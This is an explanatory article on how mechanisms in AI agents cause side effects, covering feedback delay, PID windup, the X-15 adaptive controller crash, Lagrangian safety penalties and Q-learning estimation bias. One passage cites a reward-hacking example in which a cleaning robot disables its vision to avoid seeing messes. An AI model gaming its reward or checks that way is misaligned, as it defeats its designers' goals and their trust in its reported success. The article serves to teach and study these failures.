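# Side effects of learning and control mechanisms in AI agents, and how to anticipate them

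## What a side effect of a mechanism is

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and language models that operate a computer. Each contains mechanisms, such as a controller that holds a speed or a scheduler that shares out a processor. A mechanism can do the job it was built for and still cause harm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how a power cut in San Francisco led the company's driverless cars to send so many requests for a confirmation check at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed, and the late replies added to the congestion.

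This kind of harm is a side effect of a mechanism. Control engineers knew about such side effects long before anyone built AI agents, because the feedback that steadies a machine can also make it oscillate or run away. Agents that learn have other kinds of side effects as well.

### The agent as a loop

A delivery robot carries parcels through an office building. It observes by reading its cameras and battery gauge, decides on a corridor, acts by driving down it, and learns at the end of the day by adjusting how it chooses routes based on how the deliveries went. Its actions change what it observes next. For example, a long detour drains the battery, and the robot uses the lower reading in its next decision. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its later input. Learning adds a slower loop around this one, because the robot learns from data that depend on its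 earlier choices.

A mechanism is a part of an agent, or of its training, that turns inputs into outputs by a fixed rule. The robot's motor controller turns the gap between the desired speed and the measured speed into a current. Its scheduler turns a list of waiting computations into the order in which they will run. A reward term in its training turns each collision into a deduction from a score. The rule stays fixed even when the agent learns. As the robot's choice of routes changes, the procedure that updates it stays the same.

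A mechanism's intended function is the effect the designer included it to produce. A side effect is any other effect that occurs while the mechanism works as designed. Many side effects are harmless. For example, the motor controller warms the motor housing, which causes no problem until someone mounts a temperature sensor next to it. Some side effects come from mechanisms that an agent cannot do without. The philosopher Aaron Sloman explained certain emotion-like states in intelligent machines this way.

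### Policy, reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a score, called the reward, that it receives at each step. The designer decides what earns reward. For example, a robot might get 1 for each parcel it delivers and −5 for each collision. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

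The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and most methods give later rewards less weight than early ones. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the tenth reward counts for about 0.39 of its face value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

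A value function is the agent's estimate of the return that follows from a state or an action. A state can have high value even if reaching it earns no reward. The robot earns nothing by driving to its charger, but when its battery is low, the charger has high value because recharging lets the robot make more deliveries. The designer supplies the rewards, but the agent has to estimate the values from experience, and it acts on those estimates even when they are wrong.

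### Broken parts, wrong goals and broken vases

A side effect of a mechanism arises without a broken component, so it can't be fixed by replacing a part, as a stuck sensor can. Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, which introduces a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components, even when none of them has failed, as well as from component failures.

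The Mars Polar Lander spacecraft, for example, was lost even though each component met its specification. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) reports that the legs unfolded as planned during the descent and the footpad sensors detected a vibration within their design limits. The sensors sent the computer a momentary signal, as required, and the computer shut down the descent engines, as specified. The lander then fell freely and struck the surface at about 80 km/h.

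A wrongly specified goal causes harm in a different way from a mechanism's side effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of what it calls reward hacking, in which a cleaning robot earns reward for an environment free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none. Under the paper's definition, an objective is wrong if maximising it leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. This criterion also helps to show when the goal is not at fault. A delivery robot that weaves from wall to wall because its steering corrections arrive late would drive straight with the same goal and a faster sensor, so the fault is in the steering.

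The criterion is less useful for a shaping reward, an extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning towards the real goal. Such a reward is a mechanism with its own function, but it is also part of the objective. Its side effects are therefore also specification errors, and it matters little which name we use for them.

The phrase "side effect" already has an established meaning in AI safety, which can cause further confusion. Amodei and colleagues reserve "negative side effects" for damage to parts of the surroundings that the agent's objective ignores. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it loses no reward by knocking over the vase, and doing so saves time. The harm results from an omission in the objective and affects something outside the task.

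A side effect of a mechanism comes from a part of the agent or its training, and it may affect the agent's surroundings, another part of the agent or the task itself. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) observes that much current research on negative side effects concerns those that don't prevent the agent from completing its task. A mechanism's side effects can also prevent completion. For example, a robot whose motor controller oscillates may never deliver its parcel.

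A mechanism meant to prevent an agent's side effects, such as breaking the vase, can have side effects of its own. Amodei and colleagues consider penalizing the agent according to the distance between the present state of the environment and its initial state. They point out that this penalty would also make the agent resist changes that came from nature or from other agents. Penalizing the agent's influence over its surroundings might even lead it to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

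An incident in Boston shows that the boundaries are not always clear. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe driverless cars there that stopped in front of seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The cars were programmed not to run into obstacles. Saisubramanian and colleagues class the stop as a negative side effect of incomplete knowledge because, in their view, the objective matched what users wanted and the cars lacked only the information that they could edge forward to startle the birds into flight.

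The halt also fits the definition of a side effect of a mechanism, since the stopping rule worked as its designers had written it and the trip ended. A critic could equally call the goal wrong, because the rule should have exempted obstacles that fly away. Another could fault the perception system for treating a gull like a kerbstone. Which description is right depends on what one counts as part of the mechanism and on what its designers recorded as its job. If they recorded nothing, the question has no firm answer. The developers didn't need an answer to make the repair, and they later gave the cars the missing knowledge.

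### Feedback, delay and loop gain

Feedback is negative when the returning signal opposes the change that produced it. For example, a thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. Feedback is positive when the returning signal adds to the change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the direction of the effect, not to whether it is good or bad. If the delivery robot maps a corridor better each time it drives there, and prefers well-mapped corridors, positive feedback strengthens its preference for that corridor.

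Delay is the time between a change and the response to it. Radiators stay hot after the thermostat switches them off, so the room overshoots the set temperature. A good thermostat compensates by switching off early.

The strength of a loop is its loop gain, L, the factor by which a small change has grown or shrunk after one trip round. Suppose that a steady disturbance would by itself shift some quantity by 1 unit. The first trip round the loop adds L to the shift, the next adds L², the one after that L³. As long as L lies between 0 and 1 the additions shrink, and the total settles at

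1 + L + L² + L³ + … = 1/(1 − L).

A loop gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the disturbance, and a loop gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1, each trip around the loop adds the full original disturbance again, so the total keeps growing, and above 1 each addition is larger than the last.

Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, derives the same expression for the Earth's climate, but calls L the feedback factor and uses "gain" for the total amplification. He also points out that positive feedback need not run away, contrary to a common belief. When L is below 1, positive feedback amplifies a change and the system then settles. When L is 1 or above, growth in a real system continues only until something else limits it, such as a motor reaching full power or a battery running out.

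Amplification rises steeply as the loop gain L approaches 1, which matters when estimating L in advance. Raising L from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the amplification from 2 to about 2.2, but raising L from 0.9 to 0.95 increases it from 10 to 20.

The gains of feedback loops that act on the same quantity add up, so their joint effect can be much larger than their separate effects suggest. In an example from Roe, one feedback amplifies a disturbance by a factor of 1.5 and another by a factor of 2. Their loop gains are 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6, so together they amplify the disturbance by a factor of 6, rather than the 2.5 or so one might expect. Similarly, two loops with a gain of 0.5 each are stable when a tester runs them one at a time, but produce a runaway response when both are on.

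Strong loops also take longer to show their full effect. After four trips, a loop with a gain of 0.5 has reached 1.94 of its eventual 2, while a loop with a gain of 0.9 has reached only 4.1 of its eventual 10. A test that short would measure less than half of the stronger loop's effect.

For negative feedback, the loop gain L is below zero, and the formula gives a reduction. A loop gain of −0.5 leaves two thirds of the disturbance, and −4 leaves a fifth. These figures hold if the system settles, but delay can prevent that. If each correction responds to the shift one step earlier and the loop gain is −1.2, the shift runs 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59, swinging wider each time. It never settles at the resting point of about 0.45 that the formula gives. With the same delay and a loop gain of −0.5, the shift runs 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 and approaches two thirds.

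### Recurring patterns

That widening swing is called oscillation. A mechanism corrects an error using old information, overshoots, and then has to correct the overshoot, as the weaving delivery robot does with its steering. A designer can recognize oscillation when a quantity keeps crossing its target. Strengthening the correction in response can make the swings worse.

A positive feedback loop produces self-amplification as its gain approaches or passes 1. The quantity that grows may be physical, such as loudness, but in a learning agent it may also be an estimate. Many learning methods adjust the estimated value of one state towards that of the next, so an error in one estimate can spread to others and come back larger, even if nothing in the outside world changes.

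Overreaction to frequent signals arises wherever a mechanism adds signals up, because many small signals can outweigh one large one. Suppose the delivery robot earns 0.02 for each step of smooth driving and 1 for a delivery, which ends its run. With γ at 0.99, driving smoothly in circles forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99), or 2. A delivery is worth half as much, so the better the robot learns, the more reliably it will circle.

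Some harm appears only over a long sequence of decisions, each of which looks right by itself. For example, if a scheduler always runs the most urgent task, and urgent tasks arrive as fast as the processor can finish them, a routine job such as updating the map never runs. Computer scientists call this starvation, which means that a process goes without a resource it needs because other processes keep taking it.

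Learned behaviour can also spread beyond the condition in which it earned reward. A learning algorithm usually adjusts a shared set of numbers that shapes the policy in every situation, rather than storing a separate response for each one. Rewarding the robot for stopping when a person steps into the corridor may therefore also make it stop for coat stands. Designers cannot simply remove this tendency, because the same sharing lets the robot cope with a corridor it has never seen.

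## Feedback control: delay, accumulated error and oscillation

Most feedback controllers compute a command from an error, which is the gap between a target and a measured value. The commonest design adds three terms:

u = K_P × (present error) + K_I × (sum of past errors) + K_D × (latest change in the error)

Here u is the command to the actuator, the part (such as a motor) that carries it out. The designer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Engineers call this PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms.

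The proportional term reacts immediately to the present error, but by itself it usually leaves some error. Suppose the delivery robot should climb a ramp at 1 metre per second, and holding that speed takes 2 units of motor current. With a proportional gain of 10, the controller supplies 2 units only when the robot is 0.2 metres per second too slow, so the robot climbs at 0.8 metres per second. A gain of 40 reduces the shortfall to 0.05 metres per second, but a high gain makes oscillation more likely if the measurements arrive late.

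The integral term removes the shortfall. While the robot runs slow, the sum of errors grows and raises the current until the error reaches zero. But because the sum includes past errors, it may still be larger than the ramp requires when the robot reaches its target speed. Only errors in the opposite direction can reduce it, so the robot then has to go too fast for a while.

The derivative term reduces the command when the error is shrinking quickly, which damps the overshoot, but it also magnifies noise. If noise changes a speed reading by 0.01 metres per second between samples taken a hundredth of a second apart, the derivative term registers an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. Designers usually smooth the readings first, but smoothing adds delay, which reduces the damping.

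### How delay turns a correction into a swing

A one-line model shows what delay can do to a correction that otherwise works perfectly:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t−d)

Let x be a robot's distance from the centre line of a corridor, k the share of the measured distance that each steering correction removes, and d the age of the measurement in steps. The robot starts on the line, and a push then moves it 1 unit to the side.

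| k | Delay d | Distance from the line at successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 … |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, 0.19 … |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 … |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.63, 1, −4.44, −5.94 … |

With k = 1 and no delay, the error vanishes in one step. With a delay of one step, the same k makes the error cycle endlessly. By the third entry the robot is back on the line, but the controller is still acting on the earlier reading of 1, so it steers the robot off the other side. With k = 1.5 the swings grow. A gentler correction, k = 0.25, brings the robot back without crossing the line but takes longer.

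For a delay of one step and any k above 0.25, the size of the swings changes by a factor of √k per step, so they die out if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. This limit on k is 2 with no delay, about 0.62 with two steps of delay and about 0.45 with three. An unchanged steering rule that passed its tests can therefore start to oscillate after an engineer adds a slower camera or an extra processing stage.

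### Integral windup

An integral term can keep accumulating error after the actuator has reached its limit, which control engineers call integral windup. Suppose the delivery robot, again with a target of 1 metre per second, pushes against a closed door for 10 seconds. The motor soon reaches full power, but the error stays at 1, so the sum of errors has climbed to 10 by the time someone opens the door.

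Suppose also that the integral term sets the motor to full power whenever the sum is above 2, and that the robot's top speed is 1.5 metres per second. At top speed the error is −0.5, so the sum falls by 0.5 a second and takes 16 seconds to drop from 10 to 2, during which the robot drives down the corridor at full power. The motor and the sensor both work correctly, and a test in an open corridor would not reveal the problem.

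The usual remedy is to stop accumulating error while the actuator is at its limit. Another is to reduce the accumulated error in proportion to the gap between the command and what the actuator delivered. Both require accurate information about the actuator's limit. Corrections can also accumulate in a design that doesn't explicitly sum errors. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, repeated activations of the MCAS flight software each moved the tailplane further nose-down.

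### Controllers that adjust their own gain

A gain that suits one condition may be far too high or too low in another. This was a severe problem for the X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. In dense air, a small movement of the tail turned the aircraft sharply, but at its highest altitudes, above 100 kilometres, the tail had almost no air to push against.

One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, therefore carried the Honeywell MH-96, an adaptive controller, meaning one that changes its own gains as it runs. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised its gain until the control loop reached the verge of instability and began a small limit cycle, which is an oscillation that a system sustains by itself at a steady size. A component called the gain changer monitored the size of this oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep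 the oscillation below a preset level. The MH-96 could set its gain this way without measuring the surrounding air.

Over 65 flights, the system made the aircraft respond to the pilot in nearly the same way across almost all flight conditions, and its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. Pilots usually did not notice when electronic components broke, partly because the adaptive gain compensated. NASA counted this towards the system's reliability, but it also meant a pilot could fly a degraded system without knowing it.

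The flights also revealed two side effects. Pilot commands and other stray inputs could make the gain changer lower the gain, which weakened control at bad moments. The gain also sometimes exceeded its critical value, which, combined with mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation, made the aircraft's motions grow. High altitude was a particular problem because the gain rose to its maximum to compensate for the tail, which was useless in thin air, and was then too high when the aircraft returned to thicker air. This resembles windup, except that the gain builds up instead of the sum of errors.

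On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The accident started outside the controller. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) traces it to the motor of a wingtip experiment, which began arcing at about 90,000 feet and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading while ground control repeatedly told Adams that he was in good shape. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reports that it entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound.

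The aircraft came out of the resulting spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a large limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed it. They add that engineers already knew the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain, and that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the MH-96 off. They also conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission in time.

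Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, told NASA (2015) that the limit cycle had seemed benign when engineers considered the flight control system alone. His team analyzed it with the describing-function method, an old pencil-and-paper technique for predicting when a nonlinear system will oscillate. He thought that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident with loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

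A single crash with this many causes is weak evidence against adaptive control in general. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein raised a more general objection in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). They simulated adaptive controllers with mathematical proofs of stability. The proofs assumed that the designer's model captured the structure of the machine, but the simulations included a small, fast response that the model omitted.

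The designer's model was the transfer function 2/(s+1), and the omitted part was 229/(s² + 30s + 229). For the model alone, any positive feedback gain is stable. With the omitted part included, a gain above about 17 makes the loop unstable. A controller based only on the model may raise the gain past 17, because the model gives no upper limit.

An adaptive controller can adjust its feedback gain by accumulating the product of the tracking error and the measured output, which is a form of integral control. If a small, steady vibration contaminates the measurement, it enters both factors, and their product averages above zero even when the machine is behaving well. The controller then accumulates a disturbance that it should ignore, and the gain rises for as long as the vibration lasts, eventually making the loop unstable.

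Control theorists responded by changing the adjustment rule. A dead zone halts adaptation while the error is small enough to be noise, but this means permanently tolerating a small error. Leakage steadily pulls the gain back towards a default value, which may also keep it away from the best one. Projection prevents the drift by stopping the gain at a preset boundary, but the designer must know in advance which gains are safe, and adaptive control was attractive largely because it seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

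Later flight controllers give adaptation a narrower role. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) proposes a controller for the X-15-3 that combines a schedule of preset gains with an adaptation rule that accounts for actuators reaching their limits. For its heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, NASA kept a fixed-gain controller and added an adaptive part that makes it more responsive when the tracking error is excessive and less responsive to undesirable frequencies. In 2013 NASA tested this design on an F/A-18 aircraft over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's.

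### A safety penalty that behaves like an integral controller

Many safety methods in reinforcement learning contain an integral controller as well. Suppose the delivery robot should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its collisions below a limit d. Each collision adds to a cost, and J_C is the expected total cost under the current policy, just as J is the expected return. A common approach is to turn the limit into a price. The agent learns to maximize J − λJ_C, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price:

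λ ← max(0, λ + K_I × (J_C − d))

The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that this update is integral control, since λ is a running sum of past violations. (The load-balancing rule in some mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, is another integral controller.)

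The observation explains a common pattern in training, in which the cost and the multiplier both oscillate, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues recognized this 90-degree phase shift as typical of badly tuned integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while collisions exceed the limit, so it peaks just as they come back down to the limit. The robot needs no further discouragement at that point, so the high multiplier makes it overcautious. The multiplier then falls until collisions climb back to the limit, by which time it is too low to hold them there.

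These swings matter most when the robot learns in the real world, where each violation during training is an actual collision. Proofs that the method converges to a safe policy give little assurance about safety during training. They generally assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

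They also derive the oscillation mathematically, building on work by Platt and Barr from 1988. Let x stand for the quantities that learning adjusts and g(x) for the cost minus the limit. In a simplified version in which learning proceeds continuously, x obeys

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0

where each dot means a rate of change over training time and ∇g is the direction in which the cost rises fastest. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring, whose stiffness depends on the multiplier's learning rate α, and it pulls the system towards the limit. The matrix A acts as friction and depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. If there is too little friction, the system swings.

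Adding a proportional term of strength β to the multiplier changes the friction from A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ. The extra part can never be negative, so it can add friction along the direction in which the cost changes, and it leaves the final resting point where it was. The full PID version of the rule is

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

where Δ is the present violation J_C − d, I is the accumulated violation, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost. The derivative part ignores falls in cost, so it never resists an improvement. The algorithm also keeps I from dropping below zero. Otherwise a long safe period would build up a large negative sum, and the penalty would respond late to the next violation.

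The rule sets no upper limit on I, so something like windup can occur. In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that PID control did not stop the oscillation in their algorithm. They note that the integral term usually grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. They replace the sum with a weighted average of past violations, in which older violations count for less. The average cannot keep growing the way the sum can, but under a constant violation it levels off at the size of that violation, so it loses the integral term's ability to remove a small persistent excess.

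### How much the PID version helps

Stooke and colleagues tested their rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. With the plain multiplier, they saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most environments. Proportional control damped the oscillations, often down to the level of the noise, and reduced total violations over a wide range of K_I in all four environments studied closely. Derivative control prevented overshoot in a task with a twelve-jointed robot. The proportional and derivative signals were both noisy, so they had to be smoothed first.

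Increasing K_I alone also removed the oscillations, whereas a stronger correction made them worse in the delayed steering example. But the returns fell. The penalty jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and the agent had little chance to learn its task. With a moderate K_I and a proportional term, the penalty held relatively steady and the returns stayed high.

In the experiments, multiplying all rewards by 10 had the same effect on learning as dividing the controller's gains by 10. So a designer who scales up the reward for an unrelated reason also weakens the safety mechanism. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. Training then ran almost identically across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

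Later measurements show smaller benefits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the plain multiplier, the PID version and its own method, based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It tests each with four standard learning algorithms on two simulated driving tasks. The table gives the average percentage of training during which the cost exceeded its limit.

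| Learning algorithm and task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3, CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

PID lowered the violation rate in seven of the eight comparisons, but the agents still broke the limit for 45 to 73 per cent of training. Some of the improvements are also small compared with the variation between runs. For PPO on RacecarGoal, PID's advantage is about 9 percentage points, while the standard deviations are 19 and 25.

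*Saute RL* (2022) is less favourable to PID, reporting no significant difference between it and a plain multiplier even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, PID had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1 per cent of its runs had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for the plain multiplier. Overall, the evidence that integral control causes the problem is stronger than the evidence that PID reliably fixes it.

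### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The multiplier remains the standard tool. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant in safe reinforcement learning that does not use a model of the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the plain update but warns that it can oscillate. PID is now often used as a baseline. *CSPO* (2026) includes it in its comparisons and notes that PID's added terms bring more settings to tune.

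ADRC is one attempt to improve on PID control. An observer, meaning a running estimator, uses recent costs to estimate the combined effect of everything the controller doesn't model, and the multiplier compensates for it. The limit also starts at the agent's current cost and tightens gradually, deliberately allowing some early violations to avoid an abrupt correction. Zhang and colleagues present ADRC as a way to avoid the trial and error of PID tuning, though their results suggest that some remains. On RacecarGoal with PPO, changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20 to 70 per cent, still below PID's 79 per cent in the same test.

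Other researchers have returned to the augmented Lagrangian, a 1969 method that adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. Stooke and colleagues had already noted that this penalty produces damping much like that of their proportional term, and an extra curvature term that may not help. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports steadier multipliers with the augmented version. The penalty seems to add little computation. In a training-time comparison, a standard algorithm took 10.1 seconds with it and 10.5 with the plain multiplier.

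*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same penalty to a harder problem, where a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state. These multipliers oscillate more than a single multiplier does, partly because the network generalizes across states. A high multiplier at a hazard can spread to safe states nearby, and the agent then avoids those too.

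Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to the plain method in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If the policy is held fixed, the objective is linear in λ, so the best λ is zero when the cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value when it is above. Engineers call switching between extremes like this bang-bang control. Yu and colleagues change the objective so that the best λ can lie between these extremes, and they find it by numerical search.

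Tuning is even harder with several limits at once. In tests for *LOCU* (2026), PID multipliers tracked their limits with reasonable stability only in a narrow range of settings, such as an integral gain of 0.001. All the multipliers influence the same policy, so correcting for one limit can disturb the cost that another multiplier controls.

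## Value learning: errors that grow through the agent's own estimates

A feedback controller corrects itself against outside measurements, whereas an agent that learns values corrects many of its estimates against its other estimates.

Q-learning is the best-known method of this kind. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. Each step brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, and the agent then changes its estimate:

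Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The sum r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) is the target, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards it. Suppose the delivery robot's estimate for turning into a corridor is 4. It turns in, earns no reward, and its highest estimate for an action there is 6. With γ at 0.9 the target is 5.4, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises from 4 to 4.14.

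Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. It lets the robot learn from every step, without storing the whole trip and waiting until the delivery to calculate the actual return. If the robot has found a shortcut beyond a junction, a single later step into the junction from any direction updates the estimate for that step to partly reflect the shortcut. Because the target is based on the best next action, whatever the robot does next, the robot can learn about a good policy while exploring with a worse one.

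### Why the largest estimate is too high

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the ten estimates then averages about 1.54. That average is about 0.56 with two actions and 2.5 with a hundred. Q-learning uses the largest estimate in its target, so it systematically selects positive errors.

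The largest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates sum to zero, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. For ten actions and C = 1, it is too high by at least a third.

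Bootstrapping then compounds the bias, with the discount rate γ acting as the loop gain. If every state has ten equally good actions, and every update adds fresh errors of the same size, the average overestimate b settles where b = γ × (b + 1.54). This is about 14 when γ is 0.9 and about 152 when γ is 0.99. Real errors usually shrink as the agent gathers data, so a designer should not expect these exact figures, but they show how strongly the loop can amplify an error.

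In practice, the overestimation varies from state to state, which can distort the agent's choices. A uniform overestimate would do little harm, because the agent only compares actions with one another. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) describes a small task in which one action ends the run with a reward of 0, and the other leads to a state with eight actions whose rewards vary randomly around a common average. When that average is below zero, the agent should avoid the noisy state, but the largest of the eight noisy estimates makes it look attractive. When the average is above zero, the same bias helps, and ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest.

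Van Hasselt and his co-authors also looked for the bias in the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to play Atari video games from the screen image. They compared its estimates with the returns it collected in six games. The estimates ended up consistently too high, sometimes vastly, and in the two games with the most extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began. The games contained almost no randomness, so randomness in the environment can't explain the errors.

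### Two estimates, and the opposite bias

Double Q-learning keeps two estimates of each action's value and trains them on different experience. One selects the action that looks best, and the other estimates that action's value. In the example with ten equal actions, the second estimate's errors are independent of the first's, so its value for the selected action averages 0 and there is no bias.

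Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt and colleagues built for neural networks, avoids training a second network by using DQN's existing target network as the second estimate. The target network is an older copy of the main network that stays fixed between periodic refreshes, so it shares many of that network's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that overestimation persists in Double DQN. They trained two estimates on separate samples of experience, which reduced the overestimation further and gave better results in 47 of 57 Atari games. Their main version, in which the two estimates share a network but have separate outputs, ran only 11 per cent slower than Double DQN.

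A more cautious approach takes the lower of two value estimates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced it for agents that learn a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic). In these agents, the critic's overestimate of an action can reinforce itself, because the actor then takes that action more often and the critic bootstraps from the overestimate again.

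Taking the lower of two estimates can make the bias negative. If two estimates of a single action's value have independent standard normal errors, the lower one averages 0.56 below the true value. With several actions, taking the lowest estimate for each action lowers the values, but then taking the largest across actions raises them. Lan and colleagues derived the net bias for equally good actions with errors distributed uniformly between −τ and τ. The table uses their formula and gives the bias as a multiple of γτ.

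| Estimates per action | Bias with 2 actions | Bias with 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.82 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.46 |
| 4 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.40 |

Using four estimates removes the bias almost exactly when there are ten actions, but produces a large underestimate when there are two, so a number of estimates that works in one task may not suit another.

Fujimoto and colleagues accept that their method may underestimate values, which they consider far preferable to overestimating them. The policy avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates tend not to spread. But the agent may never try a good action it has underrated, and so never collect the experience that would correct the estimate. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) describes this problem in a popular algorithm that takes the lower of two estimates. A variant without that step overestimated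 values but performed much better.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, show how underestimation can sustain itself. In their example, an agent in state A can stay there for a reward of 1.1 per step, or move to state B and receive 1 for the move and for every step after it. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, staying in A forever is worth 110 and moving is worth 100.

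Suppose the agent values state A at 100.16. Staying looks worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or about 100.26, against 100 for moving. If each estimate carries an error of up to 1 in either direction, the agent identifies staying as better only 62 per cent of the time. Averaging the values of its right and wrong choices gives 100.16 again, so the estimate stays too low. At the correct value of 110, the gap between the actions is 10, which is too large for the errors to change the choice, so the estimate stays at 110. The value the agent reaches can depend on its starting estimate.

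### How estimates diverge

Overestimated values usually stop growing at some level, however wrong. A different combination of mechanisms can make estimates grow without limit, even in an example with only two states. The agent learns a single number, w, and estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w. The first state leads to the second and no step earns a reward, so both true values are 0 and w should be 0.

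The target for the first state is γ × 2w, and the estimate is w. An update of the first state alone therefore changes w by α(2γ − 1)w, which multiplies it by

1 + α(2γ − 1)

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08. Starting from 1, w reaches about 2.2 after ten updates and 2,200 after a hundred. Each update moves the first estimate towards its target, but also moves the target 1.8 times as far in the same direction.

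Three ingredients produce this result, and reinforcement learning researchers call the combination the deadly triad:

- Bootstrapping makes the target depend on w. If the agent used the actual return of 0 as its target, each update would multiply w by 0.9.
- Function approximation, which means computing many values from a smaller set of shared numbers, ties the two states together. If the agent stored their values separately, the first would move to 0.9 times the second and stop.
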